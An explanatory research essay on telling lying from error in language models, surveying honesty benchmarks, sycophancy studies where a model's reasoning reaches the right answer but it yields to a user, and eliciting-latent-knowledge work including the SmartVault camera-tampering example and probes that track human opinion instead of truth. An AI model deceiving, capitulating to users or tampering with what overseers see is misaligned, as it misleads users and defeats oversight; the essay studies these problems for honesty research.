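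An honest speaker asserts what she believes, while a liar asserts something she believes is false to make someone else believe it. Neither definition depends on whether the assertion is true. A man who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells a tourist that it is would be wrong but honest. If he told her "Canberra" to mislead her, he would be lying, even though Canberra is the capital.

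*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy in language models. By its definitions, a model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends someone to accept the statement as true, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. The paper separates the two because many tests described as measuring honesty only measure accuracy, so a model can improve its score by learning more facts.

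Some speakers are neither honest in this sense nor lying. Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, asserts something she doesn't believe, but she wants her pupils to learn what the evidence supports. A model that answers "Sydney" could also be going against its belief without aiming to mislead. Even a well-established gap between its belief and its answer therefore wouldn't show that it lied, because a lie also requires an aim to mislead.

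The definition of honesty relies on the link Moore noticed between asserting something and believing it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models predict that speakers will respect this link. They described a speaker, Robin, in twelve situations and asked models to rate how likely she was to make each of four remarks. In one situation, she has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models rated it possible that she would say it isn't safe. Most of the models' ratings fitted the rule "assert what you believe" better than a rule based on evidence, like Lackey's.

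The models applied the rule less well when they had to interpret a remark. They often thought that Robin could have said "it is safe, but I don't believe it is" in situations where, by their own ratings, she would not have said it. With reasoning switched on, this happened in 27% to 58% of those situations, depending on the model family. These results concern how models interpret someone else's speech, so they don't show whether the models assert what they themselves believe, since a con artist also knows that people expect assertions to match beliefs.

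### Telling the belief from the assertion

To call the answer "Sydney" a lie, we need evidence beyond the answer itself that the model believes something else. With people, this evidence often comes from their actions, as when someone says a bridge is safe but takes a long detour to avoid it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model in an ordinary conversation only produces more text. If it gives opposite answers in two conversations, it is unclear which one reflects its belief.

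A prompt can change what a model believes, so the answer it gives in a neutral setting doesn't always show what it believes elsewhere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen. Its claim to be Qwen looks like a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations. But the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without strong evidence against it or something close to a jailbreak. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was honest.

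Another method compares what a model says with what it chooses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and a decision about the same case, and argues that if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should add no information about the truth. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of an infection and recommends treatment for 50 of them. If 25 of those 50 turn out to be infected and only 5 of the others, the model's choices drew on information that its stated 30% left out. Its belief would then differ from what it stated, but this wouldn't show that the model was hiding anything, since it may be bad at putting its uncertainty into numbers.

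A probe provides evidence that doesn't come from the model's answer, so a divergence between the probe's reading and the answer might be relevant to honesty, but only if the state the probe reads is a belief.

### Confabulation, "deception" and heterogeneity

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the step from divergence to lying. They compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with a linear probe on the last layer. For each question, they recorded how probable the correct answer was according to the model and according to the probe. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement, which these invented probabilities for Canberra illustrate:

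| Kind | Probe's probability for Canberra | Model's probability for Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "Deception" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. Heterogeneity is a pattern across many questions, where the model does better on some and the probe does better on others. For example, the probe might be more certain about capitals and the model more certain about authors.

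Liu and colleagues used yes-no questions from web searches, science exam questions, and a set of true and false factual claims. Most disagreements between the probe and the model occurred where one of them was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on the search and exam questions. On the factual claims, the researchers found a significant number of "deception" cases, but also many in which the probe was wrong. The models answered only 50% to 51% of those claims correctly, barely above chance. The researchers used one prompt for each set and suspect that a better one would change the results, especially for the factual claims.

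In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper describes a mistake the paper warns against, which is to conclude from a model's 70% accuracy and a probe's 75% that the model hides the answer to 5% of the questions. The accuracies would be the same if the probe alone were right on 15% of the questions and the model alone on 10%. The paper's results support this second possibility. For GPT-J on the exam questions, a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model, so each had information that the other lacked.

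Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probe's advantage to better calibration. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When they trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the exam questions and 4.0 on the factual claims. The probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the search questions, which the talk leaves out.

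Later results mostly support this caution. In the Volvo example, the model was confident of a wrong answer, while the probe ranked the right ones first but gave them low scores. By these definitions, that is confabulation. The "deception" category can also include innocent errors. Many of Qwen3-0.6B's errors in the logic test would probably fall into it, although shifting the threshold corrected most of them.

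However, Liu and colleagues studied models that didn't reason before answering, and they didn't test what happens when a user pushes for a particular answer. Uncertainty explains errors less fully under that pressure, because the errors may all favor the answer the user wants.

### A random flip and a systematic one

If a model's answer changes because of a comma, the change is not evidence about the model's honesty, but changes that regularly favour the user's opinion need another explanation. To tell the two apart, a researcher could take questions with two plausible answers and ask each one twice, first neutrally and then with an opinion such as "I think it's Sydney", choosing the opinion by coin toss. If the changes in the model's answers are random, about half of them should go towards the user's opinion.

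Suppose that she gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that the model yields to askers. If it does, 80% of its changes go towards the asker's view, and if it doesn't, 50% do. After one change towards the asker's view, the probability that the model yields is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.515 ≈ 0.08

After five in a row, it is:

(0.05 × 0.8⁵) / (0.05 × 0.8⁵ + 0.95 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.36

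She needs seven changes in a row toward the asker's view before yielding becomes more likely than not. If one of the first five had gone against that view, the probability of yielding would be only about 12%. The result also depends on the starting figure of 5%, which may be too low, since researchers have often found that models give way to users. If she had started from 50%, five changes in a row would have brought her to 91%.

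The calculation treats the changes as independent, so they should come from different questions. Mentioning Sydney might also make the model more likely to say "Sydney", regardless of who prefers it. The researcher can check this by mentioning the city without endorsing it, as in "I used to live in Sydney". If the answers change as much as before, the opinion didn't cause the change.

Even a model that certainly yields to the asker's opinion need not be deceiving anyone. It may treat that opinion as evidence and change its belief, which would make its new answer honest. Or it may have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One sign of a reflex would be continued whining when the owner is clearly sceptical.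 Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is systematically wrong, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

A similar test for the Canberra model would vary what the asker is likely to believe. If the model says "Sydney" to mislead, it should have less reason to do so when the asker says she has an atlas open. If it says "Sydney" just as often, a reflex is more plausible. A change in its answers would be only weak evidence of deception, because mentioning an atlas might also prompt a more careful answer.

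### When the reasoning holds and the answer gives way

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied a divergence that appears when a user keeps objecting. They asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence, for example by expressing doubt, appealing to an expert or suggesting a wrong answer. In each round, they compared the model's answer with the conclusion of its reasoning trace, the text the model writes before answering. A separate run of Qwen3-32B extracted that conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer.

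In one case, Qwen3-32B had to say where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", its reasoning again reached the correct option, C, but it then answered D.

Their main measure is the "latent-at-first-flip" rate. It is the share of questions, among those a model first answers correctly and later gets wrong, where the reasoning still reaches the correct conclusion in the first round with a wrong answer.

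| Model | General-knowledge questions | Harder exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 50.7% of 67 flips | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, separate reasoning | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning inside its reply | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate stage of reasoning creates the gap. The figures for GPT-OSS and Gemma are based on too few flips to add much, so the case depends on Qwen3-32B. But the rates in the table are shares of flips, and reasoning also changes how many flips there are. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B flipped 12.0% of the time with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. Multiplying these figures by the rates in the table suggests that its reasoning stayed correct but its answer became wrong on roughly 6% of questions with reasoning on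 and 4% with it off. Flips in which the reasoning also failed changed much more, falling from about 26% of questions to 6% with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to have prevented ordinary capitulation, and to have added only a few cases of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters right after the reasoning. In 84% of the cases where the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, the correct letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. The model could apparently have answered correctly at that point, but it then wrote a reply with a different letter. The errors were concentrated in the rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong option, and Li and colleagues think the model's attention to that option outweighed its own conclusion.

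This looks more like lying than anything in Liu and colleagues' results, because the model wrote down the correct answer and then asserted another. But the user in the tonsil example had only asked whether the model was sure, so the model can't have answered D to agree with him. The traces may also be less definite than they appear. When GPT-4o reviewed 100 of these cases, it extracted the same conclusion in 86 and found no clear conclusion in 13. Li and colleagues interpret this as a partial separation between reasoning and answer rather than as a model that "knows and lies".

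In other cases, the reasoning itself shifts towards the wrong answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. In one example, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens where tectonic plates meet and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentions the village and leans towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

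To find such sentences, Duszenko generated 20 continuations of the reasoning from just before each sentence and 20 from just after it. He counted a sentence as an anchor if the share of correct final answers differed between the two sets by at least 50 percentage points. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished the anchors of wrong agreement from the anchors of correct reasoning with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 74% to 85%.

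Duszenko suggests that agreeing with the user requires the model to suppress what it knows. If so, the model would hold one belief while reasoning towards another. But a probe can recognise sentences that agree with the user without any suppression, for instance because they mention the user. In Falcon-H1R, a classifier that saw only the text did better than the probe (75.9% against 67.2%). In the Llama-based model, the probe did better by 15 points, so that model's hidden states held something that the text didn't show.

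The change during the reasoning fits a simpler account, in which the model has come to favour the user's option by the time it answers. Its answer then matches its latest leaning, even if it reasoned badly to get there. Duszenko also finds that agreement builds up as the model reasons, since a probe on the last token of the prompt did worse than one on the anchor. In the smallest model, though, the probe was already right 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, compared with 77% at the anchor, so much of the signal was present before the reasoning began.

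### Benchmarks that infer belief from answers

Most honesty tests for language models don't read hidden states, because they have to work on models whose internals are private. They take the model's belief to be what it says when it has no reason to lie. For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to state a falsehood, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They also asked the model a neutral question about the same fact three times and, for yes-no facts, added two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a different statement under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having "no belief", and its statement can't count as a lie.

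The headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it rewards models with few consistent answers. Among the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, Llama-3.2-1B had the fewest lies, at 13.1%, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of the examples. In the remaining 73%, it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied more often, in 26.6% of the examples, but was explicitly honest in 47.6%. Counting only honest statements and lies, 51% of Llama's answers were honest, compared with 64% of Claude's.

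Ren and colleagues recalculated the scores without the cases that lacked a belief. Larger models still tended to lie more, though the relation was weaker. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model trained for programming, gives both the plain score and a score for only the cases where the evaluators could identify the model's belief.

Unstable answers also cause a problem that this correction doesn't remove. Suppose that the Canberra model receives each question in a randomly chosen wording, so that it answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, and that pressure has no effect on it. The neutral and pressured answers will often differ anyway:

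| Neutral answers that must agree | Items with a "belief" | Items counted as lies | Lies among items with a "belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 28% | 12% | 45% |
| 5 | 9% | 4% | 42% |

Requiring agreement removes most of the unstable items and so reduces false accusations, but an unstable item that passes by luck is almost as likely as before to produce one. The check is weaker if the researcher repeats one wording, as in MASK's three neutral questions. Repetition reveals randomness in how the model chooses its words, but not sensitivity to the wording, so a model that always picks its top-scoring answer would pass every time. The pressured prompt is bound to have a different wording, so that sensitivity could still cause a false accusation.

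Other tests vary in how carefully they establish the belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats the model's answer to a science question asked without any context as its belief, and counts a change towards the user's preferred answer as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from the model in its ordinary role as an assistant and keeps only the questions it answers correctly. Duszenko asks each question ten times and keeps those the model gets right more than half the time. That almost rules out guessing among four options, but it keeps questions the model gets right only six times in ten, so some of the errors under pressure would have happened without it.

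*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separates the belief from the pressure differently, by showing the model its earlier answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions, and asking how likely the answer is to be true. This helps when the instructions told the model to answer falsely, since it might otherwise keep following them. But the model's estimate is still an answer, and may change with the wording of the question.

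Asking the model whether it lied has the same weakness. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this after freeing it from its assigned role, and its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. *Did you lie?* (2026) trains probes on the hidden state behind the reply to such a question and compares three wordings. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "Did you lie" and 0.79 for the other two, which asked whether the model had been honest and whether its answer had been truthful. The best wording differed from model to model.

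Intention is even harder to measure from answers. In MASK, Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and don't test for it separately. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. When Smith and colleagues gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model wrote a narrative describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before he assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to fool anyone, because it seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, and writing dialogue for a character who lies isn't lying.

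## What a divergence offers for eliciting latent knowledge

Someone who wants a correct answer from a model may not care whether the model is lying, as long as there is some way to get the answer. If the hidden states favour Canberra while the model says "Sydney", reading the states is useful whatever caused the error. In AI safety, the hardest cases are those where nobody can look the answer up. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases.

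### The guarded vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow the complicated sequences of actions the system might take. The designers therefore train a predictor that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

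Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the tampering isn't visible on screen. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

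The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly when they can't tell. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into an answer, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers are identical in the simple scenarios, so the training data doesn't distinguish between them. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

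Christiano and colleagues give informal signs of knowledge rather than a definition. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and the model performs better because of this tracking. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement for beliefs.

### Why stability doesn't separate the two reporters

Suppose the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and a researcher asks about it in ten wordings. In all ten cases, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there, because a person watching the footage would think so. Their answers stay the same because rewording the question changes neither what happened in the vault nor what a person would conclude from the video.

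On this question, the translator would have an internal stability of 1.0 and the simulator 0. But only someone who already knew the diamond was gone could calculate those scores. On questions whose answers people know, both reporters score 1.0.

The same doubt applies to the Canberra probe, which is a small reporter. People wrote its training labels, which cover facts that people know. Ten readings of "Canberra" are equally consistent with a probe that tracks which city is the capital and one that tracks which city an informed person would name. Fifty-nine readings would not distinguish the two either.

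Stability does rule out a reporter that follows the surface wording. A reporter might learn to say yes to any question containing "still" because most such questions in its training set had that answer. It would then say that the diamond is still on the pedestal, but might deny that the diamond is on the pedestal at the moment. Excluding this fault matters because a probe direction that scored nearly perfectly on one set of questions fell almost to chance when researchers replaced some of the words.

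Rewording may also expose a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives this reporter as the counterexample to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with that state. If a person watching the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond was there, the reporter says it is there in nine states out of ten, and its answers contain nothing beyond the person's guess. In the vault, the predictor's state is settled before anyone asks a question, so the reporter could give the same random answer to all ten wordings. In a language model, each wording produces a different state, so the reporter would tend to contradict itself.

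The full safety condition would separate the translator from the simulator, because it covers close cases in which the same footage hides a theft. Rewording the question doesn't test those cases, because the vault stays the same. A researcher could stage thefts that leave no trace on camera and check which reporter detects them. But a reporter that imitated a person who knew about the staged tricks would also pass, and it would still miss a trick nobody had thought of.

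Christiano and colleagues suspect that consistency checks in general have this weakness, because a bad reporter only has to seem consistent to the people checking it. If consistency were enough to establish the truth, people would not also need to prefer simple explanations to complicated ones that fit the same observations. They admit the argument is far from conclusive.

### Contrast-consistent search

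A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a truth probe without labels, so the probe can't copy labelers' mistakes. CCS instead uses a consistency check, based on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The researcher writes it out once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", runs the model on both texts, and saves the hidden states. The most obvious difference between the two states is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts from each state the average over all the texts that end in the same word. A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as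 small as possible, averaged over many questions:

consistency term = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence term = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, and the confidence term penalises this. These are the values for some possible readings of the Canberra question:

| p₊ ("Yes") | p₋ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
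|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that is right about everything and one that is wrong about everything both reach zero loss. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two interpretations, which requires labels. They also describe using conjunctions to choose without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

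"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of yes-no questions and left one out of the averages because its training had included most of the sets. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that the two answers came up equally often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. More than half of CCS's 4-point lead over the rebalanced answers came from one model, T5.

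CCS was also less sensitive to the prompt. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the rebalanced answers. The Canberra example supposes this kind of steadiness. However, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all the prompts for a set and adjusted the states for each prompt separately, so the figure doesn't show how a fixed probe would handle a new wording.

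They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of incorrectly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but in UnifiedQA the accuracy of the rebalanced answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

### Other features that pass the test

CCS assumes that few features of a text other than truth behave this way under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-no feature of a question does. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it contains an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the CCS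 loss are zero for every question, although the probe ignores whether either text is true.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could compute the feature or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each one. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

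In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. A third version avoided this problem by never stating her opinion on the question. In its worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else. Two simpler methods that don't use labels remained accurate.

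The Alice experiments are the relevant ones for the vault. A model predicts human writing better if its states represent what different people believe, and one person's beliefs are about as consistent under negation as the truth is. A search for consistent features can therefore find a human simulator. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal this, because Alice's view of companies doesn't depend on the wording.

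Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss separately on five sets where CCS works well. The full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy. The confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%, but the consistency term alone, which is the part based on the logic of truth, reached only 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and these often include the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts that the researcher built into the data. Their replacement looks for a direction along which the two states of each pair cancel out, relative to how much the states vary there. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The researcher still has to supply pairs that differ in truth and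 in little else.

Later methods have the same trouble with prominent features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's outputs instead of its states, searching for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. It can find a concept only if that concept already stands out in the model, and whether a camera is showing the truth may stand out less than what the camera shows.

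Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods under less favourable conditions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

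Canavan and colleagues also tested the training strategy from the vault example, which is to train on easy questions and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B version. None of the other methods passed 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands they trained on were safe, as they would be in practice. No method did reliably well across the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check them against.

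### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test whether a probe stays right while answers go wrong, a researcher needs a model that has the right answer and reliably gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by training eight models on each of twelve sets of questions. Each learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the model accepts a sum in a Bob prompt only if the sum's first digit is one too high.

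They trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, then applied them to prompts with Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the training doesn't determine which of the two a probe learns to predict. A probe that learned to predict the model's answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

Probes on the middle layers still mostly gave the correct answer. The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an AUC of 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closes about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

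Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Someone who chose a layer only by its accuracy on Alice's questions might not notice this, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that came close to the best score.

In one of the twelve sets, Bob thinks that the capital of a region is its largest city, much as in the Canberra example. This set is one of the least informative, because the models hardly learned Bob's mistake and the AUCs at the two ends were 0.89 and 0.93, which left almost no gap to close.

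For one model, Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues also varied the phrasing by giving each question one of at least ten templates. The best probe with labels closed 83% of the gap, compared with 87% when every question used the same template. CCS closed none of it, compared with 67% with a single template. A method without labels is supposed to work when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Trained that way, CCS closed only 15% of the gap on average across all the models, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions.

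These results are the best evidence that a divergence can be useful, because the probes recovered answers that the models had learned not to give. But the probes only had to avoid Bob's mistakes, which never appeared in their training. The experiment has no equivalent of the human simulator, a feature that matches the correct labels on every training question and is wrong only where people are wrong. The models also had to keep the correct answer available because they needed it for Alice.

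Mallen and colleagues' second approach flags unusual internal states in a model but does not identify the right answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many more detectors on such models and found none that worked for every model and task.

### Conversations, characters and secrets

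A fixed probe doesn't always track the truth when the pressure comes from a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe trained on a model's first answers and left unchanged when the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, so it was a poor check on that answer. This result and the one with Bob can both be right, because Bob's name triggers a mistake that the model learned in training, whereas a user's reply adds something that the model may treat as evidence.

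*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a truth probe trained on plain statements to statements in a chat format. The probe's scores shifted overall, but it still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper also fits a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in some past era from falsehoods they didn't, and its direction was almost at right angles to that of the truth probe. If models generally store what people believe separately from what is true, comparing the two directions might let a researcher tell a human simulator from a direct translator. The paper cautions that its truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

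Reading the hidden states may not be necessary to recover what a model has been trained to conceal. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In all three settings, the most effective methods needed no internal access, because the researcher simply writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model finish it.

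Other recent work again tries to train a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report on it, so that the reporter has access to the model's own states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how much its evaluator can check, varying this level, and then asks for the output that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available in training, so this approach depends on the model generalizing from cases that can be checked to cases that can't, which is the same step that worried Christiano and colleagues.

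### Pooling many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use only the model's answers. They ask whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can explain its responses to many different prompts about that case.

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case, the researchers collected sixteen responses: a numerical probability, two judgements on a scale, and thirteen yes-no decisions. Some of the decisions were bets that win r points if the event happens and lose one point otherwise. Such a bet is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). Setting r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 gave thresholds of 33%,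 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that thinks the probability is 25% should refuse the first bet and accept the other three, and an observer who saw only those decisions could tell that its belief lies between 20% and 33%.

Real answers are noisier than that, so Smolin and Wilder fit a formula to them:

log-odds of answering yes to prompt j = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

Here z is the belief about the case, and α and β are fixed for each prompt. The term α_j plays the same role as Qwen3-0.6B's threshold offset, so the formula can account for a wording that favours "yes" in every case. In the Canberra example, a researcher could ask about many countries in the same ten wordings, estimate which wordings favour the largest city, and give less weight to the answers they produce.

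For the most capable of the nine models, the inferred belief predicted responses the researchers had held back. It put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

For the best models, one question provided almost all of this information. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the stated probability alone and measured how much of the advantage over guessing remained. For example, if an observer could order 90% of the pairs correctly using all the other responses and 87% using the stated probability, the remaining share would be (87 − 50) / (90 − 50), or about 93%. The best models' actual share was over 90%. Weak models' stated probabilities were a much poorer summary of their beliefs.

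A model's stated probability doesn't always match its decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when the prompt gave them a threshold, while the strongest models mostly didn't. Beliefs also changed between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a case's probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. If a model reasons before it answers, varying only the wording therefore misses an important way it could easily have reached a different belief.

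### Probes and pooled answers compared

Pooling only requires asking the model questions, so outsiders can use it on models such as GPT-5.6, whose hidden states they can't see. A probe needs those states, which in practice limits independent researchers to models whose weights are public.

Collecting sixteen responses to each of 500 cases means 8,000 responses for each model and subject, plus the work of writing prompts that should all depend on the same belief. With the best models, a single question gives most of the same information. A probe uses the hidden states from a run that the model makes anyway, so each reading takes almost no extra computation. Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting labelled statements and checking that the probe isn't tracking something else. Those checks have to be repeated for every new model, because a probe works only with the states of the model it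 was trained on.

The two methods also fail in different ways. A probe can pick up Alice's opinion, a statement's political leaning or the beliefs of the people who labelled its training data, which need not affect what the model does. Pooling answers cannot have this fault, because it infers whichever belief best predicts the model's responses. For the same reason, it misses information that never affects a response. It would not have helped with the questions for which Gekhman and colleagues never sampled a correct answer. A model that gave Bob's mistake in answer to every prompt, or that kept up a deception, would appear to believe what it said.

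Neither method solves the human simulator problem. If a model answered every question about the vault as a person watching the footage would, its sixteen responses would be fully consistent with one another, and the belief inferred from them would be that the diamond is safe. A probe trained on people's labels might give the same result.

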